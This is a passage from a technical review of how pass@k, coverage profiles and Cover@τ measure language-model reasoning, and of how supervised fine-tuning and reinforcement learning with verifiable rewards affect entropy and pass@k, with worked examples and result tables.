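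Aphale and Liu use mean accuracy in this way. One of their fine-tuned coding models had a pass@1 of 0.187 before reinforcement learning, and they conclude from this that about 19% of groups of eight would carry no signal. If every problem had that success rate, pass@10 would be about 0.87, but they measured 0.70, so success rates must differ between problems. Pass@8 cannot exceed pass@10, so at least 30% of groups of eight on those evaluation problems would contain no correct rollout. The thresholds are still correct for individual prompts. Mean accuracy is a better guide when every success rate is low, because the probability of a mixed group is then close to g times p.

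A better method is to sample each prompt n times, estimate the probability that a group for that prompt is mixed as 1 − [C(n − c, g) + C(c, g)] / C(n, g), and average the estimates over prompts. This average can rank checkpoints differently than accuracy does. For example, Zhang and colleagues found more mixed groups at a checkpoint with slightly lower mean accuracy.

### The coverage profile

Pass@k is based on correct answers, while SFT works with the probabilities of particular responses. The coverage profile, which *The Coverage Principle* introduced and Malladi and colleagues apply to SFT, connects the two. For a data source π_D and a model π, it is

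Cov_N = Pr[π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N],

where the source writes the response y to a prompt x. This is the share of the source's responses that fall outside the model's coverage at scale N, so lower values are better. If a teacher writes a certain solution with probability 0.2 and the model writes it with probability 0.01, the ratio is 20. The solution is outside the model's coverage at N = 16 but inside it at N = 32.

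The profile leads to a bound on the number of samples needed. Suppose someone draws K responses from the model and keeps the best one, a procedure called best-of-K sampling. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected reward of this procedure is exactly pass@K. If Cov_N is at most one half, then

K ≥ 2N log(1/ε)

samples are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_N + ε of the source's own. For example, let N be 16, Cov_N be 0.1 and ε be 0.05. The bound then requires 96 samples. If the source is right 90% of the time, pass@96 is at least 0.75. The Cov_N term allows for responses that are out of reach, and ε allows for bad luck on the rest. The logarithm arises because an event with probability 1/(2N) fails to happen in 2N log(1/ε) attempts with probability at most ε. There is also a worst-case result in the other direction, which shows that a budget of this order can be necessary.

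Two models can have the same average training loss but different coverage. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, the cross-entropy loss of a whole response is the mean of log(π_D/π), whereas the coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same quantity. Suppose this log-ratio is 1 for every response under one model, while under another it is 0 for 90% of responses and 10 for the other 10%. Both models have the same loss, but the first has no responses outside its coverage at N = 16, while the second gives a tenth of the source's responses a probability about 22,000 times lower than the source does. *The Coverage Principle* reports that, in experiments where small models had to find paths through graphs, coverage could get worse during training while the loss kept improving, and that coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did when N was large.

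The source's probabilities are usually unknown, unless the source is a teacher model that reports them. Malladi and colleagues therefore use pass@K as a stand-in when they test TailSFT, their method for improving coverage during fine-tuning. They suggest choosing K close to the number of rollouts in reinforcement learning.

The substitution is reasonable but approximate, since pass@K counts any correct response, including solutions the source would never produce. Good coverage of a source also helps only to the extent that the source is correct. According to *The Coverage Principle*, if the source is correct only 10% of the time, covering its correct responses to within a given error requires about ten times the sampling budget and ten times better coverage.

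### Lucky guesses

If a model has any chance of solving a problem, its pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, even if it is only guessing. Dragoi and colleagues demonstrate this with probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics tasks. The test set had only 30 different answers, and a model without reinforcement learning on these tasks reached a pass@k of 1 at k = 8,192. Choosing at random among 30 answers would give a pass@128 of 0.987. With four-option multiple choice, random guessing gives 0.90 after only eight attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

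*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which uses pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, offers several replies. It concedes that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but the models it tested produced correct outputs at k = 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of samples. It also checked mathematical solutions by hand and included programming tasks.

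How much guessing can raise pass@k at realistic values of k depends on the number of possible answers. On the OMEGA problems, guessing is likely to succeed within 128 attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would give a pass@128 of only 0.12, but a pass@1,024 of 0.64. Guessing is least effective on programming tasks, because a program that passes a thorough set of tests is very hard to produce by chance.

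### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A response can also reach the right answer through flawed steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this makes pass@k an unreliable measure of reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but counts a response only if both its answer and its written reasoning (chain of thought) are correct. If one of the two correct answers in the earlier group of 16 came from flawed reasoning, the estimate for k = 8 would fall from 0.767 to 0.5.

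They applied both metrics to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. The original model caught up with the trained one on pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K. They also inspected solutions by hand and confirmed that the original model often reached correct AIME answers through faulty reasoning.

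The trained model had much less of an advantage on two other mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original model could solve the problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement. The judge can also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues combined its verdicts in three ways, from requiring one approval to requiring all of them, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But the new metric is also vulnerable to rare errors at large K, because at K = 1,024 a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts a single flawed solution.

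CoT-Pass@K is better for testing whether a model can reason its way to a solution, but ordinary pass@k is more suitable for predicting whether GRPO will have a learning signal. Like pass@k, GRPO's reward depends only on the final answer.

Wen and colleagues prove that, with large groups of rollouts, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer. Suppose a quarter of rollouts reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so sound rollouts have an average advantage of +1.31 and unsound ones −0.44. However, every rollout with a right answer gets an advantage of +1.53, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to produce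 right answers, in which case GRPO could reinforce the habit.

### Rare successes and Cover@τ

Even when correct answers don't come from guessing or faulty reasoning, pass@k at large k gives a lot of credit for solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* argues that a very large k adds noise and makes models harder to tell apart, so it uses k no larger than 32.

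To make reliability explicit, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. For the uniform model, Cover@0.2 is 1 and Cover@0.8 is 0. For the split model, both are 0.5. At low thresholds, the metric measures what Dragoi and colleagues call breadth, the share of problems a model solves at least occasionally, and at high thresholds it measures depth, the share it solves dependably.

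They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1 the weights are equal, so the area under the Cover@τ curve is pass@1. As k grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero. Half of it falls below 0.083 for pass@8 and below 0.0054 for pass@128. If one model has a higher Cover@τ than another at every threshold, it also has a higher pass@k at every k. The reverse does not hold. The uniform model's pass@k is at least as high as the split model's at every k, but the split model has a higher Cover@τ at high thresholds.

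The choice of metric can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on integration problems. They tried GRPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm), and KL-Cov (a method designed to prevent entropy collapse).

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
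| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO had higher average accuracy than KL-Cov and solved more problems at least a fifth of the time, but KL-Cov solved more problems reliably. On a harder set of OMEGA probability problems, the model without reinforcement learning had the best pass@k at large k. Its lead depended on very rare successes, and its coverage dropped sharply when only problems solved at least 2.5% of the time were counted.

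Rare successes still matter for reinforcement learning because a run may return to the same prompt many times. Dragoi and colleagues' OMEGA runs went through the training data 30 times with 32 rollouts per prompt each time, for a total of 960. A problem with a success rate of 0.005 would yield at least one success in only 15% of groups of 32, but almost certainly would over the whole run, even if the policy never improved. Pass@k with k equal to the group size therefore indicates how much signal there is at the start, while a larger k gives a rough idea of what a long run might find. Cover@τ at a high threshold is more relevant to users, who usually see a single answer.

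Cover@τ does not address the other objections. Dragoi and colleagues note that it too checks only the final answer. It is also hard to estimate at low thresholds, because with 16 samples a success rate of 0.01 usually looks the same as zero.

### Cost and noise

The unbiased estimator needs at least k responses per problem, so measuring pass@1,024 on 30 problems takes at least 30,720 responses. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at k = 8 to limit sampling and draws exactly eight responses per problem. When the number of responses equals k, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1. This is the noisy method that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times as many responses as k.

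*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an exact formula for the standard error of the pass@k estimate on a single problem. With a success rate of 0.125 and k = 8, the standard error is 0.47 for eight responses and 0.29 for 16. When the estimate is averaged over 30 such problems, these fall to about 0.09 and 0.05. Even with 16 responses per problem, a five-point difference in pass@8 between two models could easily be noise.

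Statistical models can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate these metrics. Tironi and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the success rates of all problems in a benchmark and calculate the metrics from that distribution, rather than estimating each success rate separately. They tested this on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per problem. Using only five attempts per problem, they predicted pass^k and the average of pass@1 to pass@k, both at k = 60. On a large science benchmark of 3,600 questions, the mean error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they put the observed success rates directly into the formulas. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points and from 14.8 to 6.6. The unbiased estimator was still more accurate when there were at least k attempts.

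*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also uses a statistical model, but estimates average performance and its uncertainty rather than pass@k. For a single problem with right-or-wrong answers, its estimate of the success rate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2), a classical rule. Two successes in 16 attempts give 0.17. Sixteen failures give 0.06 rather than zero, since a problem the model has not yet solved may still be solvable.

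More samples per problem reduce the noise from sampling responses, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. When Tironi and colleagues used five attempts on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, their 95% confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, partly because another set of 30 problems could have given a different result.

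## What reinforcement learning does to entropy and pass@k

RLVR usually raises pass@1 and lowers policy entropy. It can also lower pass@k at large k enough that the original model solves more problems than the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about how closely the declines in entropy and pass@k are linked, and about whether an earlier SFT stage contributes to them.

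### Why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

A correct rollout consists mostly of tokens that were already likely, since those are the tokens the policy samples most. Rewarding the rollout makes them likelier still. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. If an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount Δz(a), the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by approximately

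ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. In an idealised algorithm called the natural policy gradient, the logit change is proportional to the token's advantage A(a), which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)),

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while the only alternative has a probability of 0.2 and succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate is 0.52, so the advantages are +0.08 and −0.32, and the covariance is about +0.09. With a learning rate of 0.5, entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.46 nats. If the success rates were swapped, the covariance would be −0.09 and entropy would rise to 0.54 nats. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents,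 proves that a negative covariance also raises entropy at the level of whole responses. In the two-token example, the rise would be temporary because the covariance would turn positive once the better token became the more likely one.

The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit change by the token's probability, which favours tokens that are already common. The same formula applies if we treat a whole method as a single action. Suppose a model uses one correct method 60% of the time, uses another correct method 20% of the time and otherwise fails. Both methods have an advantage of +0.2, but the logit of the common method rises three times as fast. The rarer method even loses a little probability, even though it is always correct, because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average. Training can therefore reduce the variety of correct solutions even when the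 reward treats them all equally.

These formulas assume that each logit can change independently, but in a real network all logits depend on shared parameters. Cui and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the drop in entropy at each step followed similar curves. Both were large early on, and the covariance then shrank but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. Easier prompts had higher covariances, as expected when the model's most likely answers are usually right. A fall in entropy early in training can therefore be a sign of useful learning.

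### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also measured how entropy and accuracy change together. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. None went through SFT first, and the main runs had no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Entropy, averaged over the tokens of the models' own responses to training prompts, dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

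The team found that one formula fitted all of these runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number shrinks. It cannot shrink below one, which corresponds to zero entropy, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. For example, if a were 0.3 and b were 0.8, accuracy would be 31% at 0.5 nats and 47% at 0.1 nats, and it could never exceed 50%.

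The formula predicted well in this setting. For the Qwen2.5 models, the team fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps and used them to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants barely changed between three reinforcement learning algorithms. They also varied smoothly with model size, which suggests that developers could estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models.

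A good fit does not establish that accuracy rises because entropy falls. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, because both depend on how far training has progressed. At low entropy, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the formula will fit any run in which accuracy and entropy level off at about the same rate. The ceiling is also an extrapolation of where a run will end if training continues in the same way, and does not indicate what the model could achieve with a different procedure. Cui and colleagues similarly note that other studies, using different starting models or off-policy data, found different entropy patterns, and they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

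A better test is to keep entropy from falling during training and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They added an entropy bonus to the objective whenever the model's response entropy fell below its value before training, about 0.37 nats. Entropy dipped and then fluctuated around this target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was almost the same in the two runs (45.4% and 45.0%), although entropy was 0.31 nats with the bonus and 0.02 without it. The gain in accuracy therefore does not require low entropy, and the curve relating the two depends on the training method.

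Cui and colleagues tested two of their own interventions on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library verl, gives the average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
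|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The gains for the 32B model are large enough to suggest that an early collapse in entropy can keep a model from improving as much as it could. But these methods also change which tokens the model learns from, so the scores do not isolate the effect of entropy.

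### What makes entropy collapse

Jin and colleagues varied the training procedure to find out what determines how far entropy falls. They used about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy and pass@64 from 64 responses per problem. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model averaged 20.4% at pass@1 and 68.3% at pass@64. Unless labeled otherwise, each run made four updates per batch of rollouts and used the default clipping limits.

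| Training run | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit loosened | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower clipping limit tightened | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
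| Only tokens with advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. By default, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has increased by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens that appeared in successful rollouts. Raising it to 28% let these tokens become more likely, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. The lower limit restricts how far the probabilities of tokens in failed rollouts can fall. Loosening it from 20% to 28% let rare tokens become even rarer, which worsened the collapse, while tightening it to 12% had the opposite effect.

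GRPO can split a batch of rollouts into several parts and update the model after each one. From the second update on, the rollouts come from a slightly older policy than the one being trained, so the updates are off-policy. More off-policy updates made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under the raised upper limit, where it was already rising. They also increased the reward on training problems considerably, but going from one update per batch to four added less than a point to test accuracy and lowered pass@64 by three points.

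Less diverse training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of the training problems with subsets of the same size that they chose by clustering to be less varied. The clustered subsets led to lower entropy at every size but one, and smaller subsets generally led to lower entropy than larger ones. A model trained on 616 problems was still about as accurate as one trained on the full set.

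The last two rows of the table fit the covariance account. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so raising their probability leaves less for the alternatives, and lowering it leaves more. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the entropy collapse.

During training, the diversity of the model's responses closely tracked its entropy, but accuracy did not. Across the runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on a programming benchmark, and 0.63 on a test of instruction following. Entropy's correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. The averages suggest that pass@64 improves once entropy passes a threshold, rather than rising steadily with it. Across all the methods tried, runs that ended below 0.05 nats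 had a pass@64 of 68% to 73%, while those that ended above 0.1 nats had 72% to 76%, with no further benefit from much higher entropy. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so small differences between runs mean little.

Outside mathematics, average pass@64 fell in every run, including those with high entropy. On the programming and instruction-following tests, it was 55% before training and between 44% and 53% after.

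### Whether reinforcement learning extends or narrows a model's reach

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue and colleagues. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

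In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others at several points during training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the drop in pass@256 came later. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the length of training. Across the six algorithms compared, pass@256 on the same test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored at least as high as the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily cause a clear drop in pass@256 at every stage of training.

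Two further analyses support the view that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also computed the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model, which measures how surprising each token is on average. The base model found these responses about as predictable as its own most typical ones, which shows that it could readily produce them, but the team analysed only two problems this way.

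They also tested whether lower entropy explains the narrowing by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On one benchmark, this raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, since a higher temperature does little to restore a method that training has made very rare. This suggests that changing the temperature after training does not fully repair the loss, but it leaves open whether keeping entropy high during training would have prevented it.

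Wen and colleagues responded to this work by questioning the metric. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, their trained model kept its lead over the base model on AIME. Yue and colleagues had already checked some solutions by hand and found sound reasoning for most of the hardest problems that the base model solved, though there were few such problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but interpret the fall differently. They note that pass@256 can hardly improve on a problem the model already solves sometimes. If p is the success rate, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. At a success rate of one in eight, pass@256 is already almost 1, so a problem with even one success among eight rollouts is likely to be near the maximum. More training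 on that problem can still concentrate the policy on its most probable solutions, which may reduce success on other problems.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

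Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, but in this study a wrong answer earns a reward of −1, so training can make the sampled mistakes less likely and leave more probability for other answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. This is good evidence that the choice of problems affects whether training raises or lowers pass@256.

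The team also followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. The total number of solved problems can therefore stay the same even when the model has learned to solve new ones. Some of these changes are due to chance, however, since a model with a success rate of 0.002 on a problem has a 60% probability of failing all 256 attempts.

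ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues. According to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), it argues that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. Duration alone cannot explain the disagreement, because pass@256 fell as training went on in the experiment above. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the successful runs as both long and carefully controlled. It defines the difficulty of each problem by how the particular model performs on it at large k.

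The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Reinforcement learning mostly makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds, but it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* makes a similar distinction and concludes that a single entropy target does not suit all prompts, because easy prompts benefit when the policy concentrates on its best answers, while prompts at the edge need their entropy preserved. This difference may be one reason why average entropy is a weak guide to pass@k.

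### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) propose that the narrowing comes from SFT rather than reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved intermediate checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained one model with GRPO alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by GRPO on the same problems. SFT used one worked solution per problem. They measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

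In the standard sequence, pass@1 rose during SFT and again during reinforcement learning, while pass@32 rose considerably during SFT and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the same pre-training checkpoint, both measures improved. They call the first outcome sharpening and the second expansion. They hypothesize that a model will only refine solutions to the training problems if it has already seen them, and must otherwise find its own.

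Direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. From 10 billion tokens on, it beat SFT alone on pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. All three approaches had similar pass@k at k = 8 and k = 32.

This last result complicates the claim that SFT constrains exploration. The models that went through SFT did not finish with a lower pass@32, as they should have if SFT had closed off useful solutions. The two sequences differ mainly in which stage produced the improvement. After SFT, the models could already solve many problems within 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had less room to raise pass@32 and more room to lower it. The base checkpoints had far more room to improve, but they also could not reliably follow instructions. The team therefore gave them eight worked examples in the prompt during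 evaluation, while the trained models needed none. Some of the apparent expansion could come from learning the answer format, for which the training gave a small extra reward.

Other results in the study limit how far the finding extends:

- On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning remained behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training narrowed the gap, but using a 4-billion-parameter model did not.
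- On checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pre-training, the result depended on the random seed, and the main figures come from the seeds that worked. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but pass@32 got worse.
- With all of the roughly 23 available solutions per problem, SFT alone had a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either direct reinforcement learning or the full sequence. Adding reinforcement learning to this version of SFT gave the best pass@1.

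SFT did clearer harm outside mathematics, where it lowered scores on six benchmarks by four to eight points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the general abilities, but its pass@1 was lower.

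Earlier experiments contradict the stronger claim that sharpening arises only after SFT. Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in all their mathematics experiments, and pass@k at large k still fell. Cui and colleagues also observed entropy collapse without SFT. The results may differ because some starting models could already do more than others. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 10% of the competition problems on a single attempt but 69% within 256, so its pass@256 had room to fall, much like that of the small model after SFT. The studies also used different values of k, and a decline that appears only at 128 or 256 attempts would be missed at 32.

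SFT on a strong teacher's solutions can also widen a model's reach well beyond what reinforcement learning achieves. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested. Together with the rise in pass@32 that Bansal and colleagues measured, this makes it unlikely that SFT narrows a model's reach in general. However, their SFT runs lasted five passes through the data, about when accuracy stopped improving, so the results do not cover checkpoints whose entropy has collapsed from much longer fine-tuning.

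## How long to fine-tune before reinforcement learning

Longer supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model more accurate but a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Researchers have found this in mathematics, programming and tool use, mostly in models trained on the same demonstrations many times. They disagree about the cause. The closest experimental test gives only weak support to the most common explanation, which is that long SFT lowers policy entropy too far.

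### Why the distribution keeps sharpening

Cross-entropy training has no natural stopping point when each prompt comes with a single solution. Each update raises the logit of the demonstrated token, with a gradient equal in size to one minus the token's probability. The gradient is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

Suppose a teacher solves a quadratic by factoring 60% of the time and with the quadratic formula 40% of the time. If the data contain many of the teacher's solutions, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the 60–40 split, which has an entropy of 0.67 nats. If they contain only one solution, the loss is lowest when the model gives that solution a probability of 1, which makes the entropy zero. Adding more solutions per problem only partly prevents this drop in entropy, because after a few dozen tokens the text of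 each solution is usually unique in the dataset, so the data show only one way to continue it.

A model approaches this limit gradually. On the first pass through the data, it mainly learns patterns that many demonstrations share, and it stays uncertain where they differ. On later passes, it can lower the loss further by memorising the continuation of each prompt.

None of this has to change the model's greedy output. Doubling every logit, for example, sharpens the distribution just as halving the temperature would, but the most likely token at each step stays the same.

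In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect with a linear classifier. Once the classifier gets every training example right, larger weights lower the loss without changing any decision, so gradient descent keeps increasing them. They trained a classifier with 1,000 input features and tested it on 400 new examples. As training continued, its probabilities moved towards 0 and 1. Pass@1 kept improving but pass@k fell, because the classifier also became more certain of its mistakes. They suggest that something similar happens in large reasoning models, though their proof covers only the linear case.

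They also derive a bound that shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + V]ᵏᐟ²,

where m is the mean success rate and V is the variance of the success rate across problems. If every problem has a success rate of 0.5, the bound on pass@4 is 0.94. If further training raises the mean to 0.6 but increases the variance from 0 to 0.2, the bound falls to 0.87.

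### Pass@k during fine-tuning

The same pattern appears in small language models. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes through about 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked well before the end of training. As training went on, Gemma's 100 solutions per GSM8K problem contained fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and their embeddings moved closer together. The decline in distinct sequences of operations is the best evidence that the model was losing ways of solving problems as well as ways of wording them.

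Fine-tuning does not always lower pass@k. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 never dropped. Their growth slowed early, while pass@1 kept rising steadily. This model was larger, its training data were more varied, and it saw each demonstration only five times, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

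Reinforcement learning may not restore the variety lost during SFT. Dang and colleagues prove this for a toy problem in which several actions are equally good and one is bad. Without a penalty for drifting from the initial policy, both GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, end up choosing a single good action. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good actions in their original proportions. For example, if SFT made factoring ten times as likely as the quadratic formula, it will still be ten times as likely after training. In a real network, learning on one problem can change the balance on another, so the result doesn't predict what a full run will do, but it is a reason to care about the starting point.

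The team's GRPO runs are consistent with the theory. Pass@1 improved slowly when training started from the last SFT checkpoint and faster when it started from the checkpoint with the highest pass@4, even though that checkpoint was initially less accurate.

### Heavy overtraining in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested much heavier overtraining. They fine-tuned the base model EvoLM-4B on 100,000 mathematics demonstrations and compared a checkpoint after two epochs with one after 32. They left out weight decay and kept the learning rate constant so that any harm from long training would show. EvoLM-4B's developers had kept the test problems out of its pre-training data. The table gives results on MATH-500 and includes an earlier, lightly trained checkpoint.

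| SFT | Training loss | Token entropy (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate (2 epochs) | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Excessive (32 epochs) | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Between two and 32 epochs of fine-tuning, the model gained 0.6 points at pass@1 but lost 3.5 at pass@4. The final training loss, 0.002 nats per token, indicates how much the model had memorised. At that loss, it would reproduce a typical 500-token demonstration word for word more than a third of the time.

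Both checkpoints then went through GRPO with the same settings. The over-trained model started with slightly higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks but finished lower, rising from 11.8% to 17.5% while the moderately trained model rose from 10.8% to 20.0%.

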